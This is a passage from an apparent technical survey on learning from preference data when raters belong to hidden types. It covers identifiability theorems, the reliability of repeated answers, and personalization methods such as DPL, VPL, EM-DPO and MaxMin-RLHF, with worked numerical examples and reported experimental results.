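If the learner knew that there were only M types, 2M − 1 answers would be enough to determine the distribution of p, by the moment argument for reward mixing. For the 70/30 population, which has two types, three answers would be enough. The logarithmic requirement comes from allowing any number of types.

The constants depend heavily on β. For Δ = 0.01, the proof for the series method requires 28 answers per context if β = 1 but about 550 if β = 4. The lower bound for β = 4 shows only that fewer than seven are not enough. So it is unclear how many answers a learner needs when people have strong preferences, which is when single answers are most misleading.

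Aiyer and Shao first simulated five models with a smallest gap of 0.015 and gradually increased the disagreement between users while keeping the averages fixed. As disagreement grew, the simple method needed many more repeats, while the other three methods barely changed. When they reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.002, the number of repeats needed also rose much faster for the simple method than for the others. The randomized method used between 1 and 2.24 answers per context on average.

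They then used votes from Arena, sorting prompts into 30 groups and estimating how well five language models did in each. When the mix of prompts matched the real data, the problem was fairly easy. The simple method needed more repeated answers as they moved toward a mix designed to mislead it. That mix changed no group's share by more than a factor of five. The other methods were again robust. Both experiments simulated the repeated answers, so they do not show that real users would answer independently each time.

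### When every type labels every item

Some projects could recruit raters of every type and have each rater label every item. Shirali and colleagues show that, with these labels, a simple change to DPO finds the policy with the highest averaged reward, provided that the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method uses only items on which all types agree.

The odds that a rater chooses A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). If all types choose independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are the product of the types' odds. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so among unanimous items,

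P(A wins) = σ(number of types × averaged reward difference).

DPO can therefore fit this probability, with its implied difference h multiplied by the number of types.

This solves the earlier problem with summary lengths, where the medium summary narrowly beats the short one in single comparisons even though its averaged reward is lower. The three types' reward differences add up to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the medium summary wins only σ(−1), or 26.9%, of unanimous votes.

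The three types agree on only 9.4% of these comparisons, so the method discards more than 90% of the data. With more raters, unanimity can become extremely rare. Ten raters could represent the 70/30 population, with seven from the majority and three from the minority. When all ten agree, they choose B 99.3% of the time, but they all agree on only about one item in 10,000.

Theorem 6.2 of the paper shows that changing the loss function would not help, at least among losses that depend on an item only through the policy and the reference model. If there are more than three types, any such loss that always leads to the best policy must ignore every item on which the types disagree.

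The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to h for each pattern of votes. At the correct h, these slopes must average to zero, whatever the types' preferences are. Suppose all types but two have nearly certain preferences, with at least one of these nearly certain types on each side. Only four voting patterns are then likely, and all four include disagreement. Their slopes must average to zero whatever the other two types' choice probabilities are. This requires all four slopes to be zero, so the loss on these patterns has no effect on training.

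Split votes still contain information despite the theorem, and a developer who knows each rater's type can use it. The developer trains a separate reward model for each type, averages the models' rewards and relabels the comparisons using the averages. The developer can then run ordinary DPO on the new labels. This method uses all the data, but it requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested this method with unanimous labels in their Llama-3-8B experiment. Compared with anonymous labels, unanimous labels raised agreement with the averaged reward by 4.3 percentage points (368 test pairs) for reward models and by the same amount for policies.

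However, the experiment avoided the method's main drawback because the researchers redrew votes until the types agreed, so every item received a usable label. Comparing medium and short summaries this way would take about 11 rounds, or 32 votes, for each label. The result shows that unanimous labels are better than the same number of anonymous ones, but not that they are worth the extra votes.

### Are repeated answers independent?

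Asking people to vote again until they agree only makes sense if their earlier answers don't influence their later ones. The covariance identity and the series estimate rely on the same assumption. Real raters may remember what they said or want to seem consistent.

Suppose everyone in the uniform population has the same slight preference for A, but 43% of raters repeat their first answer when asked again. The two-answer table is then identical to that of the 70/30 population. A developer who assumed that each rater's answers were independent of one another would wrongly conclude that there were large, lasting differences between people.

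Memory also undermines the series estimate. If all raters always repeated their first answer, five answers from each rater would give an estimate of either 2.28 or −2.28. The average would then be 2.28 times the difference between the two options' shares of first answers. In the 70/30 population, this would put A ahead again, however many times the developer asked each rater.

Changes in mood or context can distort the results. If a rater's mood lasts a whole session, repeating a question within that session makes the mood look like part of the rater's type. If the developer repeats the question a month later, real changes of opinion look like random noise.

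Ghafouri and colleagues provide some evidence that ratings can be unstable. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When annotators rated the same or a nearly identical exchange more than once, 19.9% of the pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. Wording also seemed to matter in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, where 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between paired prompts that the researchers judged equivalent.

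These are numerical ratings, not choices between two answers, so they do not test independence directly. But they do suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is sometimes wrong when it assumes that a person who often changes their answer has a weak preference. That person may have no preference at all, or may be reacting to the wording, and could even look consistent if the wording stays the same.

Raters' inconsistency may also be related to their opinions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Aiyer and Shao assume the same β for everyone, so people who are simply more consistent would count for more in the average.

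Some projects deliberately give more weight to consistent people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and gives more weight to those whose answers are stable. This may reduce noise, but it also changes the mix of people the result represents. If the 70/30 raters were weighted in proportion to how often their two answers agree, the minority's share would rise from 30% to 41%, and A's share of the vote would fall from 52% to 44%. B would then win, which is the right result here because the people with the stronger preference are also more consistent. But if people were consistent for some other reason, such as a good memory, there would be no justification for giving them more weight.

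A developer can check for these problems by varying how a question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions in a later session, changing their wording and reversing the order of the options. If raters agree with themselves much more after five minutes than after a week, the quick repeats probably overstate how stable their preferences are. Linking a rater's answers to different questions, as Shirali and colleagues do, makes it harder for raters to copy an earlier answer, but it depends on how well the model predicts what the same person would say if asked the same question twice.

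## Can anonymous answers ever identify the types?

Anonymous answers can identify the types if the learner knows how rewards turn into choices, knows how many types there are, and has comparisons among enough options. For two types that follow the Bradley–Terry model, five options are enough for almost every population. The impossibility theorems still hold because they apply to methods that must work for every population, including the rare ones that the positive results exclude.

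The 70/30 population can be turned into one of these exceptions. Suppose the data also cover 100 more answers, and every rater values each of them exactly as much as B. Answer A wins 51.7% of its comparisons with each, and the other answers all tie with one another. A uniform population that puts A ahead by 0.07 produces the same win rates, so the extra answers don't help distinguish the two populations. But this depends on exact ties. If the two types valued the added answers even slightly differently, the new win rates would generally give the learner new information.

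### Counting unknowns and win rates

With n options, a Bradley–Terry type has n − 1 unknown reward differences, since adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't change its choice probabilities. With two types and their shares, there are 2(n − 1) + 1 = 2n − 1 unknowns. Anonymous comparisons give one win rate for each pair of options, or n(n − 1)/2 win rates.

| Options | Win rates | Unknowns, two types | Unknowns, three types |
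|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four options or fewer, two types have more unknowns than there are win rates, so infinitely many populations fit the same data. With five options, there are more win rates than unknowns, but the earlier questionnaire example showed that this alone doesn't guarantee that the types can be identified. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with five or more options, exact win rates determine both types' rewards and their shares, up to relabeling, except for a set of populations with measure zero.

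The proof expresses the win rates as polynomial equations in each type's strengths, which are the exponentials of its rewards. These equations always have at least two solutions, the true population and the same population with the types swapped. By a theorem from algebraic geometry, if one well-behaved test case has exactly two solutions, almost every case does. Zhang and colleagues chose a case with strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with a 30% share for the first, and used computer algebra to confirm that it has exactly two solutions. Each option after the fifth adds two unknown strengths. Its win rates against the earlier options give equations that are linear in these strengths and their product, and these equations almost always have one solution.

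### When opposites cancel

The exceptions include populations that matter for adaptive policies. Zhang and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles worlds X and Z. Each of two populations has two equally common types, and everyone values option c at 0. In the first population, one type values a at 1 and b at −1, and the other type does the reverse. In the second, one type values both a and b at 1, and the other values both at −1. In both populations, answers split 50/50 on every pair of options, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Adding more options that everyone values at 0 does not help distinguish the populations.

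Here the learner gets the averaged rewards right, since they are all 0, but the best adaptive policy differs between the two populations, as it did between worlds X and Z.

Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is almost as bad with limited data. If the types in the first population have shares of 51% and 49%, a beats c 50.46% of the time, c beats b equally often, and a beats b 50.76% of the time. A uniform population with slight preferences can match the first two rates exactly, and then a beats b 50.92% of the time. The learner needs about 850,000 comparisons of a with b for this gap of 0.16 percentage points to reach three standard errors. Generic identifiability does not prevent this problem, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how many comparisons their result requires in practice.

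### Larger choice sets and rankings

Raters can also pick their favorite from three or more options. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry makes the chance of picking an option proportional to its strength, so raters pick option a from a set with probability exp(r(a)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the set.

This gives the learner more data, but Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that exceptions remain. They let all options but one be tied for every type, so the data reveal only how often the special option wins. Here are two such populations, each with two types:

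| | Population E | Population F |
|---|---|---|
| Special option's win rate in pairs, by type | 60% for 70% of people, 20% for 30% | 80% for 20% of people, 40% for 80% |
| Overall win rate in pairs | 48% | 48% |
| Chosen from three options | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chosen from four options | 25.6% | 26.0% |
| Lead in averaged reward | −0.13 | −0.05 |

Choices among two or three options can't distinguish E from F, however many tied options the data include. Raising all four types' win rates by two percentage points and slightly changing the shares gives another pair of populations with matching data. The special option is behind by 0.04 on average in one population and ahead by 0.04 in the other, so the data can't determine even the ranking by averaged reward.

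In general, Zhao and Xia prove that choices from sets of up to 2M − 1 options cannot strictly identify M types. They also prove that choices from sets of two, three and four options together are always enough to identify two types, if there are at least four options overall. In the example, these set sizes give three different averages for the special option, the same as the number of moments that determine two success rates. Identification can still take a lot of data, since telling E from F requires about 155,000 four-way choices by the same standard of three standard errors.

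A full ranking contains more information because it links several choices by one person. In the Plackett–Luce model, a rater picks a favorite, removes it, picks again from the rest and so on, using the same rewards each time. Zhao, Piech and Xia show in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that full rankings strictly identify two types with at least four options, but do not strictly identify M types with 2M − 1 options or fewer. Generic identifiability is much easier to achieve, and holds for up to two types with six options, up to six with eight options and up to 24 with ten.

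Zhao and colleagues apply this to an earlier analysis of an Irish election. Gormley and Murphy had fitted four types of voter to rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Strict identifiability of four types requires more than seven candidates, and the generic result requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore explain the votes equally well. Counting parameters would not have revealed this problem, since the model has only 19 and five candidates allow 120 rankings.

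### Why three options reveal more than two

So far, each option has had its own unknown rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) instead assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the prompt and answer, such as relevance and style. A rater's reward for answer y to prompt x is β · ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) lists the features and β lists the weights that rater gives them. The goal is to learn f, the distribution of β across raters. This distribution may have any number of types or be continuous.

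One binary choice per rater does not identify f. The paper's proof is the cancellation above. If half of the raters have weights β and the other half −β, then every comparison splits evenly, whatever β is. Unequal shares do not solve the problem. A population split 60/40 between β and −β gives the same win rates as one in which 20% have weights β and 80% are indifferent, because

0.6σ(z) + 0.4σ(−z) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(z) = 0.2σ(z) + 0.8 × ½,

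where z is the difference in reward for a rater with weights β.

When f is unrestricted, such confusion is typical. One can always replace some opposed pairs of people with other opposed pairs, or with indifferent people, without changing any win rate. If there are only two types, such a swap would usually add a third, which is why the number of types matters so much in Zhang and colleagues' result.

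Swapping opposed pairs leaves the average of β unchanged, though, and with suitable features the learner can find that average from binary choices. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so comparisons between very similar answers depend mainly on the averaged difference. Suppose the 70/30 raters compare two answers whose features differ in the same direction as those of A and B, but only a tenth as much. The reward differences shrink to 0.1 and −0.4, and the answer on A's side wins

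0.7 × σ(0.1) + 0.3 × σ(−0.4) = 48.8%

of comparisons. It now loses, as the averaged reward says it should. The impossibility theorems allow no such step, because they do not assume that a known change in features shrinks everyone's reward differences in proportion. About 15,000 comparisons would be enough to detect this lead.

To find the rest of f, the learner needs a third option. Suppose one answer is worth z more to a rater than two others, which are equal. Expanding the chance of choosing it around z = 0 gives

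- from a pair: ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …
- from all three: ⅓ + 2z/9 + z²/27 − z³/81 + …

Averaging over raters turns the powers of z into moments. The first series has no even powers, so it contains no information about the variance of z. The second has every power, and the learner can separate its terms by changing the size of the feature difference, because halving it divides the z term by two, the z² term by four and so on. Doing this in every direction gives all the moments of β.

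A single three-way question is enough to distinguish the populations that resemble worlds X and Z. When raters choose among a, b and c, they pick c 24.5% of the time in the first population, where everyone likes either a or b, and 36.6% of the time in the second, where half of the raters dislike both. Indifferent raters pick c a third of the time. About 150 anonymous choices would separate the first population from the second, and about 2,000 would separate the second from indifferent raters.

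### What the features have to do

Chidambaram and colleagues take their positive result from econometrics, where Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved it for consumers choosing among products. Besides linear rewards and at least three options, the theorem has these conditions:

- The features must vary freely in every direction around zero. They need not take extreme values, unlike in some related theorems.
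- The moments of β must not grow too quickly, since otherwise different distributions could share all of them. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition.
- A rater's β must be independent of the features of the answers they see.

The first condition explains why the theorem does not contradict Zhao and Xia, who use a fixed list of options. If the learner could find an option with half the special option's advantage or disadvantage for every type, raters choosing among three options would pick it 32.6% of the time in population E and 33.2% in population F.

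The third condition is reasonable if a developer assigns prompts at random. It probably fails for ordinary chat logs, because people write their own prompts, and those who want short answers may ask different questions from those who want long ones.

The results also differ in what they recover:

| Data | Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One binary choice per rater | Two types, at least five options | Each type's rewards and share, with rare exceptions |
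| One choice per rater, from sets of two, three and four | Two types, at least four options | Each type's rewards and share |
| One binary choice per rater | Linear rewards, varied features | The averaged reward, but not the distribution |
| One three-way choice per rater | Linear rewards, varied features | The distribution of β |
| Many varied binary choices per rater | Linear rewards | Each rater's own β |

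If a population consists of a few types, the distribution of β has all its weight at a few points, so finding the distribution also reveals the types. If tastes vary continuously, there are no types to find. Only the last row gives definite information about a particular person, and Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of choices it requires grows with the number of features. But an assistant does not need to know which rater had which tastes, because the distribution gives it a starting belief about a new user, which it can update during the conversation.

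### Binary and three-way choices in an experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on MPI, a set of 990 phrases scored on five personality traits. They simulated three types of user who chose the phrase that suited them best. The first two types had exactly opposite weights and made up 30% of users each, and the third made up 40%. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The researchers then trained one language model for each inferred type and measured how often the model that best suited a type agreed with its preferences:

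| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types inferred from binary choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The two opposite types cancel in the binary data, so every win rate is 0.3 + 0.4σ(z₃), where z₃ is the reward difference for the third type. As this would suggest, binary choices did fairly well only for that type. Three-way choices improved results for the other two, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those with known types. The paper describes three-way choices with this method as best on both of its measures, but a single model was more accurate for type 3.

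A three-way choice also rules out two alternatives instead of one, so part of the gain could come from more information per user. Testing binary and three-way choices on types that do not cancel would help separate the two explanations. The simulated users followed the assumed choice model exactly, which real raters may not do.

### What if the assumptions are slightly wrong?

**The number of types.** With five options, two types leave only one spare win rate for checking whether the model fits. If it doesn't fit, adding a third type raises the number of unknowns to 14, and the answer is no longer unique. Three types need at least seven options by the count above, and Zhang and colleagues prove their result only for two types. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". The three-way theorem avoids choosing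 a number of types, but it relies on higher moments, which are hard to measure. If z is 1 or −1 and the feature difference is halved, the fourth moment changes the choice share by only 0.03 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 19 million choices, even if the learner already knew the other moments.

Fang and colleagues list several alternatives to the logistic choice curve, and fitting the wrong curve can produce types that do not exist. Suppose everyone has the same rewards and chooses the first of two options with probability ½σ(z/2) + ½σ(3z/2), where z is the first option's reward minus the second's. This curve is smooth, increasing and much like the logistic one. But two equally common Bradley–Terry types, one with half these rewards and the other with one and a half times as much, produce exactly the same win rates for any number of options. The averaged reward is right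 in this case, but the apparent disagreement between people comes from assuming the wrong curve.

Cyclic preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose each person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability two thirds. Fang and colleagues point out that no single set of rewards can reproduce these choices. However, three equally common types with strong preferences can reproduce them if the types rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. A learner that assumes Bradley–Terry types would mistake inconsistency within each person for disagreement between people.

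For choices among three options, the model assumes that adding an option does not change the relative odds of the others. Fang and colleagues mention the classic objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should split the bus passengers without attracting drivers. Similarly, if a and b are near-duplicates, c is different, and everyone is indifferent between any two of them, raters who treat a and b as one option will choose c half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

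If half of the raters always preferred both a and b to c and the other half always preferred c, they would produce the same choices as raters with no preference. A learner that trusts the model would therefore conclude that the population is deeply divided even when nobody has a preference. Asking each rater to compare a with c twice would reveal the mistake, provided that their two answers are independent.

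## How well do methods for language models handle hidden types?

Methods that estimate hidden types often predict a rater's choices better than a single reward model, but most of the evidence for language models comes from simulated raters who fall into two to four distinct groups. In some of these tests, the methods do no better than a single model. The experiments also involve judging one response at a time, so the theory of adaptive policies remains largely untested.

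### Showing disagreement without resolving it

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning (DPL) for data in which nobody recorded who gave which answer. An ordinary reward model assigns each response a single number. A DPL model assigns it a distribution of values, which should be wide if people value the response very differently. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the chance that response a beats response b is

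P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the probability among a fixed set of values. In both, training looks for the distributions that best explain the raters' choices.

The researchers tested DPL on real raters' choices, using the Anthropic dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They then calculated

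r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response),

which is lower when hidden context matters more. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.53 for the mixture. DPL therefore detected that information was missing, although it could not identify what that information was.

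The distributions can also be used to score responses more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its DPL distribution reduced this to 20.3% with normal distributions and 13.4% with the other version. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

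This kind of caution could hurt minorities, though. Suppose information about the Pell Grant has a value of 10 for 10% of students and −1 for the rest. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 3.3, so a normal distribution puts the 1st percentile at about −7.6, far below the lowest actual value of −1. The model would treat information that helps a few students a lot as if it might do serious harm.

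No identification result shows that the data determine the distributions DPL estimates. One answer per person can't distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice, so a wide distribution may mean either. Even correct distributions would not be enough for an adaptive policy, because DPL describes each response separately and ignores whether the same people like two responses. In worlds X and Z, a and b each please half of the population, and anonymous comparisons are the same in both worlds. A developer can use DPL to find out that a and b are controversial, but not to predict whether someone who dislikes a will like b.

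### Inferring a user's type from a few answers

A learner needs several answers from a particular user to predict what that user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called variational preference learning (VPL), which trains two networks together. An encoder takes a few comparisons that one user has labeled and produces a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that describes the user. A reward model scores a response for a given z.

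Training rewards the two networks for predicting the user's choices and penalizes them when the distribution of z differs from a standard normal distribution. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing details about a user that don't improve predictions. VPL does not require the user's age, country or group, or the number of types.

All the users in the language experiments were simulated. In the Pets dataset, two types of user agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. The other datasets use responses that GPT-4 had scored on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty, and each simulated user always chooses the response with the higher score on one criterion. The accuracies were:

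| Data and language model | Single reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disagreements only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two criteria (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Two criteria (Llama-2-7B) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

The results show that VPL can separate types, but they overstate how much it would help in practice. The researchers removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. With two opposed types, a single model can do little better than chance on the remaining comparisons.

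In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL can stop using z. If the reward model predicts fairly well from the response alone, training can eliminate the penalty by giving every user the same distribution of z. VPL then becomes a single reward model. On the data with four criteria, this happened at every penalty strength they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, VPL was 57.1% accurate, compared with 57.4% for an ordinary reward model.

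To fix this, they invent an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They train the encoder to give the invented user the opposite mean of z and the same spread, which it cannot do if it ignores the user's choices. Together with two changes to the networks, this raised accuracy to 62.2%. With two criteria, accuracy reached 63.7%, only about a point above an ordinary reward model. VPL did no better than the ordinary model there, even when z varied between users. A variable that differs between users may therefore still do little to predict what they want.

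Neither paper proves that its method finds the true types. Many varied answers from one person can identify linear rewards, but VPL is meant to work with only a handful. Its training can also fail even when the data contain the necessary information.

### Adding response times

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also infer a new user's rewards from a few choices. They train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on many sets of choices, each from one type of person. Given some of a new person's choices as examples, the transformer predicts their next one without further training.

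Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can predict wrongly for some people even after seeing unlimited choices between two options. The transformer averages a person's choices and applies one fixed linear transformation to recover the rewards, but a linear transformation cannot undo the curve that links rewards to choices. A learner that could undo the curve would be able to recover a linear reward function from enough varied choices, so the paper goes too far in describing this failure as a fundamental limit of binary choices.

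Their solution is to record how long each choice takes. They assume a drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If a choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, then

difference in reward = average choice / (2 × average response time).

Someone who prefers A by 4 units takes 0.12 units of time to choose on average, and someone who prefers it by 40 takes 0.0125. Both choose A almost every time, so their choices alone would hardly distinguish them.

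The averages must come from people of the same type. In the 70/30 population (70% prefer A by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 4), the average choice is 0.034 and the average time is 0.198. The formula then puts A ahead by 0.09, although B has the higher averaged reward. Sun and colleagues assume that the learner can average over many people it knows to be of one type, which ordinary chat data would not allow.

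They tested the method on 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods, treating a few participants as a new type. Using response times raised accuracy for the new type from 58.1% to 60.5% with four examples, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. This is evidence from real behavior, but the participants had already rated every food, and the model used those ratings as features. Response times would probably be less informative in a chat, where they also depend on how long it takes to read the answers.

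### Sorting raters into groups

Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate language model for each type. Their method, EM-DPO, applies expectation–maximization to DPO. The developer chooses the number of types, K, and starts with K copies of the same model. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate each rater's type.** For each type, multiply its current share of the population by the probability that its model would have made all of the rater's choices. Dividing by the sum over types gives the probability that the rater belongs to each one.
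2. **Update the types.** Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Then train each type's model with DPO, weighting each rater's choices by the probability that the rater is of that type.

For example, suppose two types are equally common and a rater has made three choices. The first type's model gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, while the second type's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Multiplying each set gives 0.504 and 0.06, so the rater belongs to the first type with probability 0.504 / 0.564, or 89%. The rater's choices then get a weight of 0.89 in training the first model and 0.11 in training the second.

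The identification result for three-way choices only partly supports EM-DPO. The result assumes linear rewards, whereas EM-DPO trains whole language models. Expectation–maximization may also converge to a poor solution even if the data are sufficient to identify the types.

The personality experiment described earlier used one answer per person. A second experiment linked each person's answers, using simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training users answered 32 questions, choosing each answer with a probability equal to its share in a real opinion poll of their country. Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO was 73.5% accurate and ordinary DPO was 73.0% accurate. Training on the true country labels reached only 74.0%, so knowing the type could hardly have improved accuracy on this test.

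The simulation also removed some of the structure that a method for hidden types should find. Real people's opinions on religion and politics are often related, but within each country, the simulated users answered each question independently. The only differences between users that persisted across questions were therefore between countries.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and collected 971 comparisons. They described each rater by the average content and length of the answers the rater had chosen, sorted the raters into three clusters and fitted a small reward model to each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However,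 the baseline was less accurate than a coin toss, which makes the improvement look larger. The clusters also matched the true groups only moderately well, even though the groups differed in preferred answer length, which is easy to measure.

### Choosing one policy for several groups

A developer who has found the groups may still have to deploy a single policy for users of unknown type. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to give the worst-off group as much reward as possible. They first assign each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat both steps. They then train the language model in rounds. In each round, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the language model to increase that group's reward.

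Chidambaram and colleagues use regret instead, which is the reward a group loses compared with the best policy for that group alone. To make the largest regret as small as possible, they train a policy on all the comparisons, calculate each group's regret, give more weight to the groups with high regret, and repeat.

The two goals can lead to different policies. In the earlier example of summary lengths, type A values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, type B at 4, 1 and 0, and type C at 0, 1 and 0. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, a policy that protects the worst-off group always writes medium summaries, which give everyone 1. This leaves types A and B with a regret of 3. A policy that minimizes the largest regret chooses randomly between short and long summaries. This reduces the regret of types A and B to 2 each, but type C gets 0.

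The worst-off rule, unlike regret, depends on constants that comparisons leave undetermined, so MaxMin-RLHF needs some other way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

The experiments with MaxMin-RLHF also used simulated raters. In the first experiment, 80% of raters wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained with an ordinary reward model, and positive, short ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. This was an easy case, because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

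In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from pairs of groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model was 66.8% accurate for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second. The sorting procedure had placed every rater in the right group after four rounds.

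Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the resulting language models with the original model, Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. In one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. With an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as many raters from the first group as from the second, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. With equal numbers of raters, they were 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF's average advantage over this balanced baseline ranged from 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate was about 7 points, and it is unclear whether MaxMin-RLHF does better than balancing the data.

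Chidambaram and colleagues report a largest regret of 1.73 for their method in the country experiment, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. These improvements are clearer than the differences in accuracy, but the regret calculation uses the rewards and groups that EM-DPO estimated. A mistake in sorting into groups could therefore affect both the policy and its measured regret.

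The methods differ in the data they need and the theory behind them:

| Method | Answers per rater | Identification result | Raters in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | One | None | Real people using two known standards |
| VPL and its swap-guided version | Several | None | Simulated |
| In-context adaptation | Several, with response times | For linear rewards, with averages over many people of one type | Simulated, and 42 real people choosing food |
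| EM-DPO | One three-way choice, or several choices | For linear rewards and three-way choices | Simulated, partly from opinion polls |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several | None | Simulated |
| Clustering by Gopinadh and colleagues | Several | None | Simulated |

### When do different users help one another?

If users share some tastes, data from one user can improve predictions for another. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) notes that the evidence for personalization is mixed, since Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that methods without it often did as well or better. Kang tries to explain, with a theorem, when personalization should work.

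In the model, a user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. All users share the features, but each has their own weights. The learner has to estimate the features and weights from choices, and it always has the identity of the user it is serving.

Suppose the features are detail and humor. If every user gives them equal weight, choices depend only on their sum, so the learner could mistake some of the detail for humor and still predict every choice correctly. Adding users who like detail but dislike humor would reveal the mistake. Kang's user-diversity condition requires users to differ enough that any feature error that would change the best response for some user also noticeably changes some users' rewards. The condition holds if the users' weights vary in every feature direction, which requires at least as many users as features.

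Kang proves that, under this condition, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many prompts it answers. The learner fits a model to all the choices so far and favors responses that the model scores highly. If the condition fails, then by the theorem regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of prompts.

However, the second half of the theorem appears to apply to no cases. Kang also assumes that each user's best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin, and that the set of possible models is compact (roughly, bounded and including its limits). Under these assumptions, two models that give all users nearly the same rewards must recommend the same responses. An error that is almost undetectable from users' choices therefore does no harm, and the diversity condition seems to hold automatically. Kang's guarantee for stored data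 relies on these assumptions and does not require diversity.

Diverse preferences among existing users should matter more for serving users who join later. If all existing users give detail and humor equal weight, their choices reveal little about how to serve someone who wants detail without jokes. The theorem covers a fixed set of users, so it does not apply to this case.

Kang's main simulation had ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds. Regret soon leveled off, as the theorem predicts for a population that meets the diversity condition. Kang did not report results for a population that fails the condition, so the simulation does not test whether diversity is necessary.

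The theorem also concerns a different problem from reward mixing. Kang's learner can collect data on each user over many prompts, whereas a reward-mixing learner starts every episode without knowing the type. Kang's simple strategy works because it keeps sampling varied responses and learns from the user's choices among them. In world X, however, taking the action with the highest expected reward gives the learner no information about the type.

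### Acting over a whole conversation

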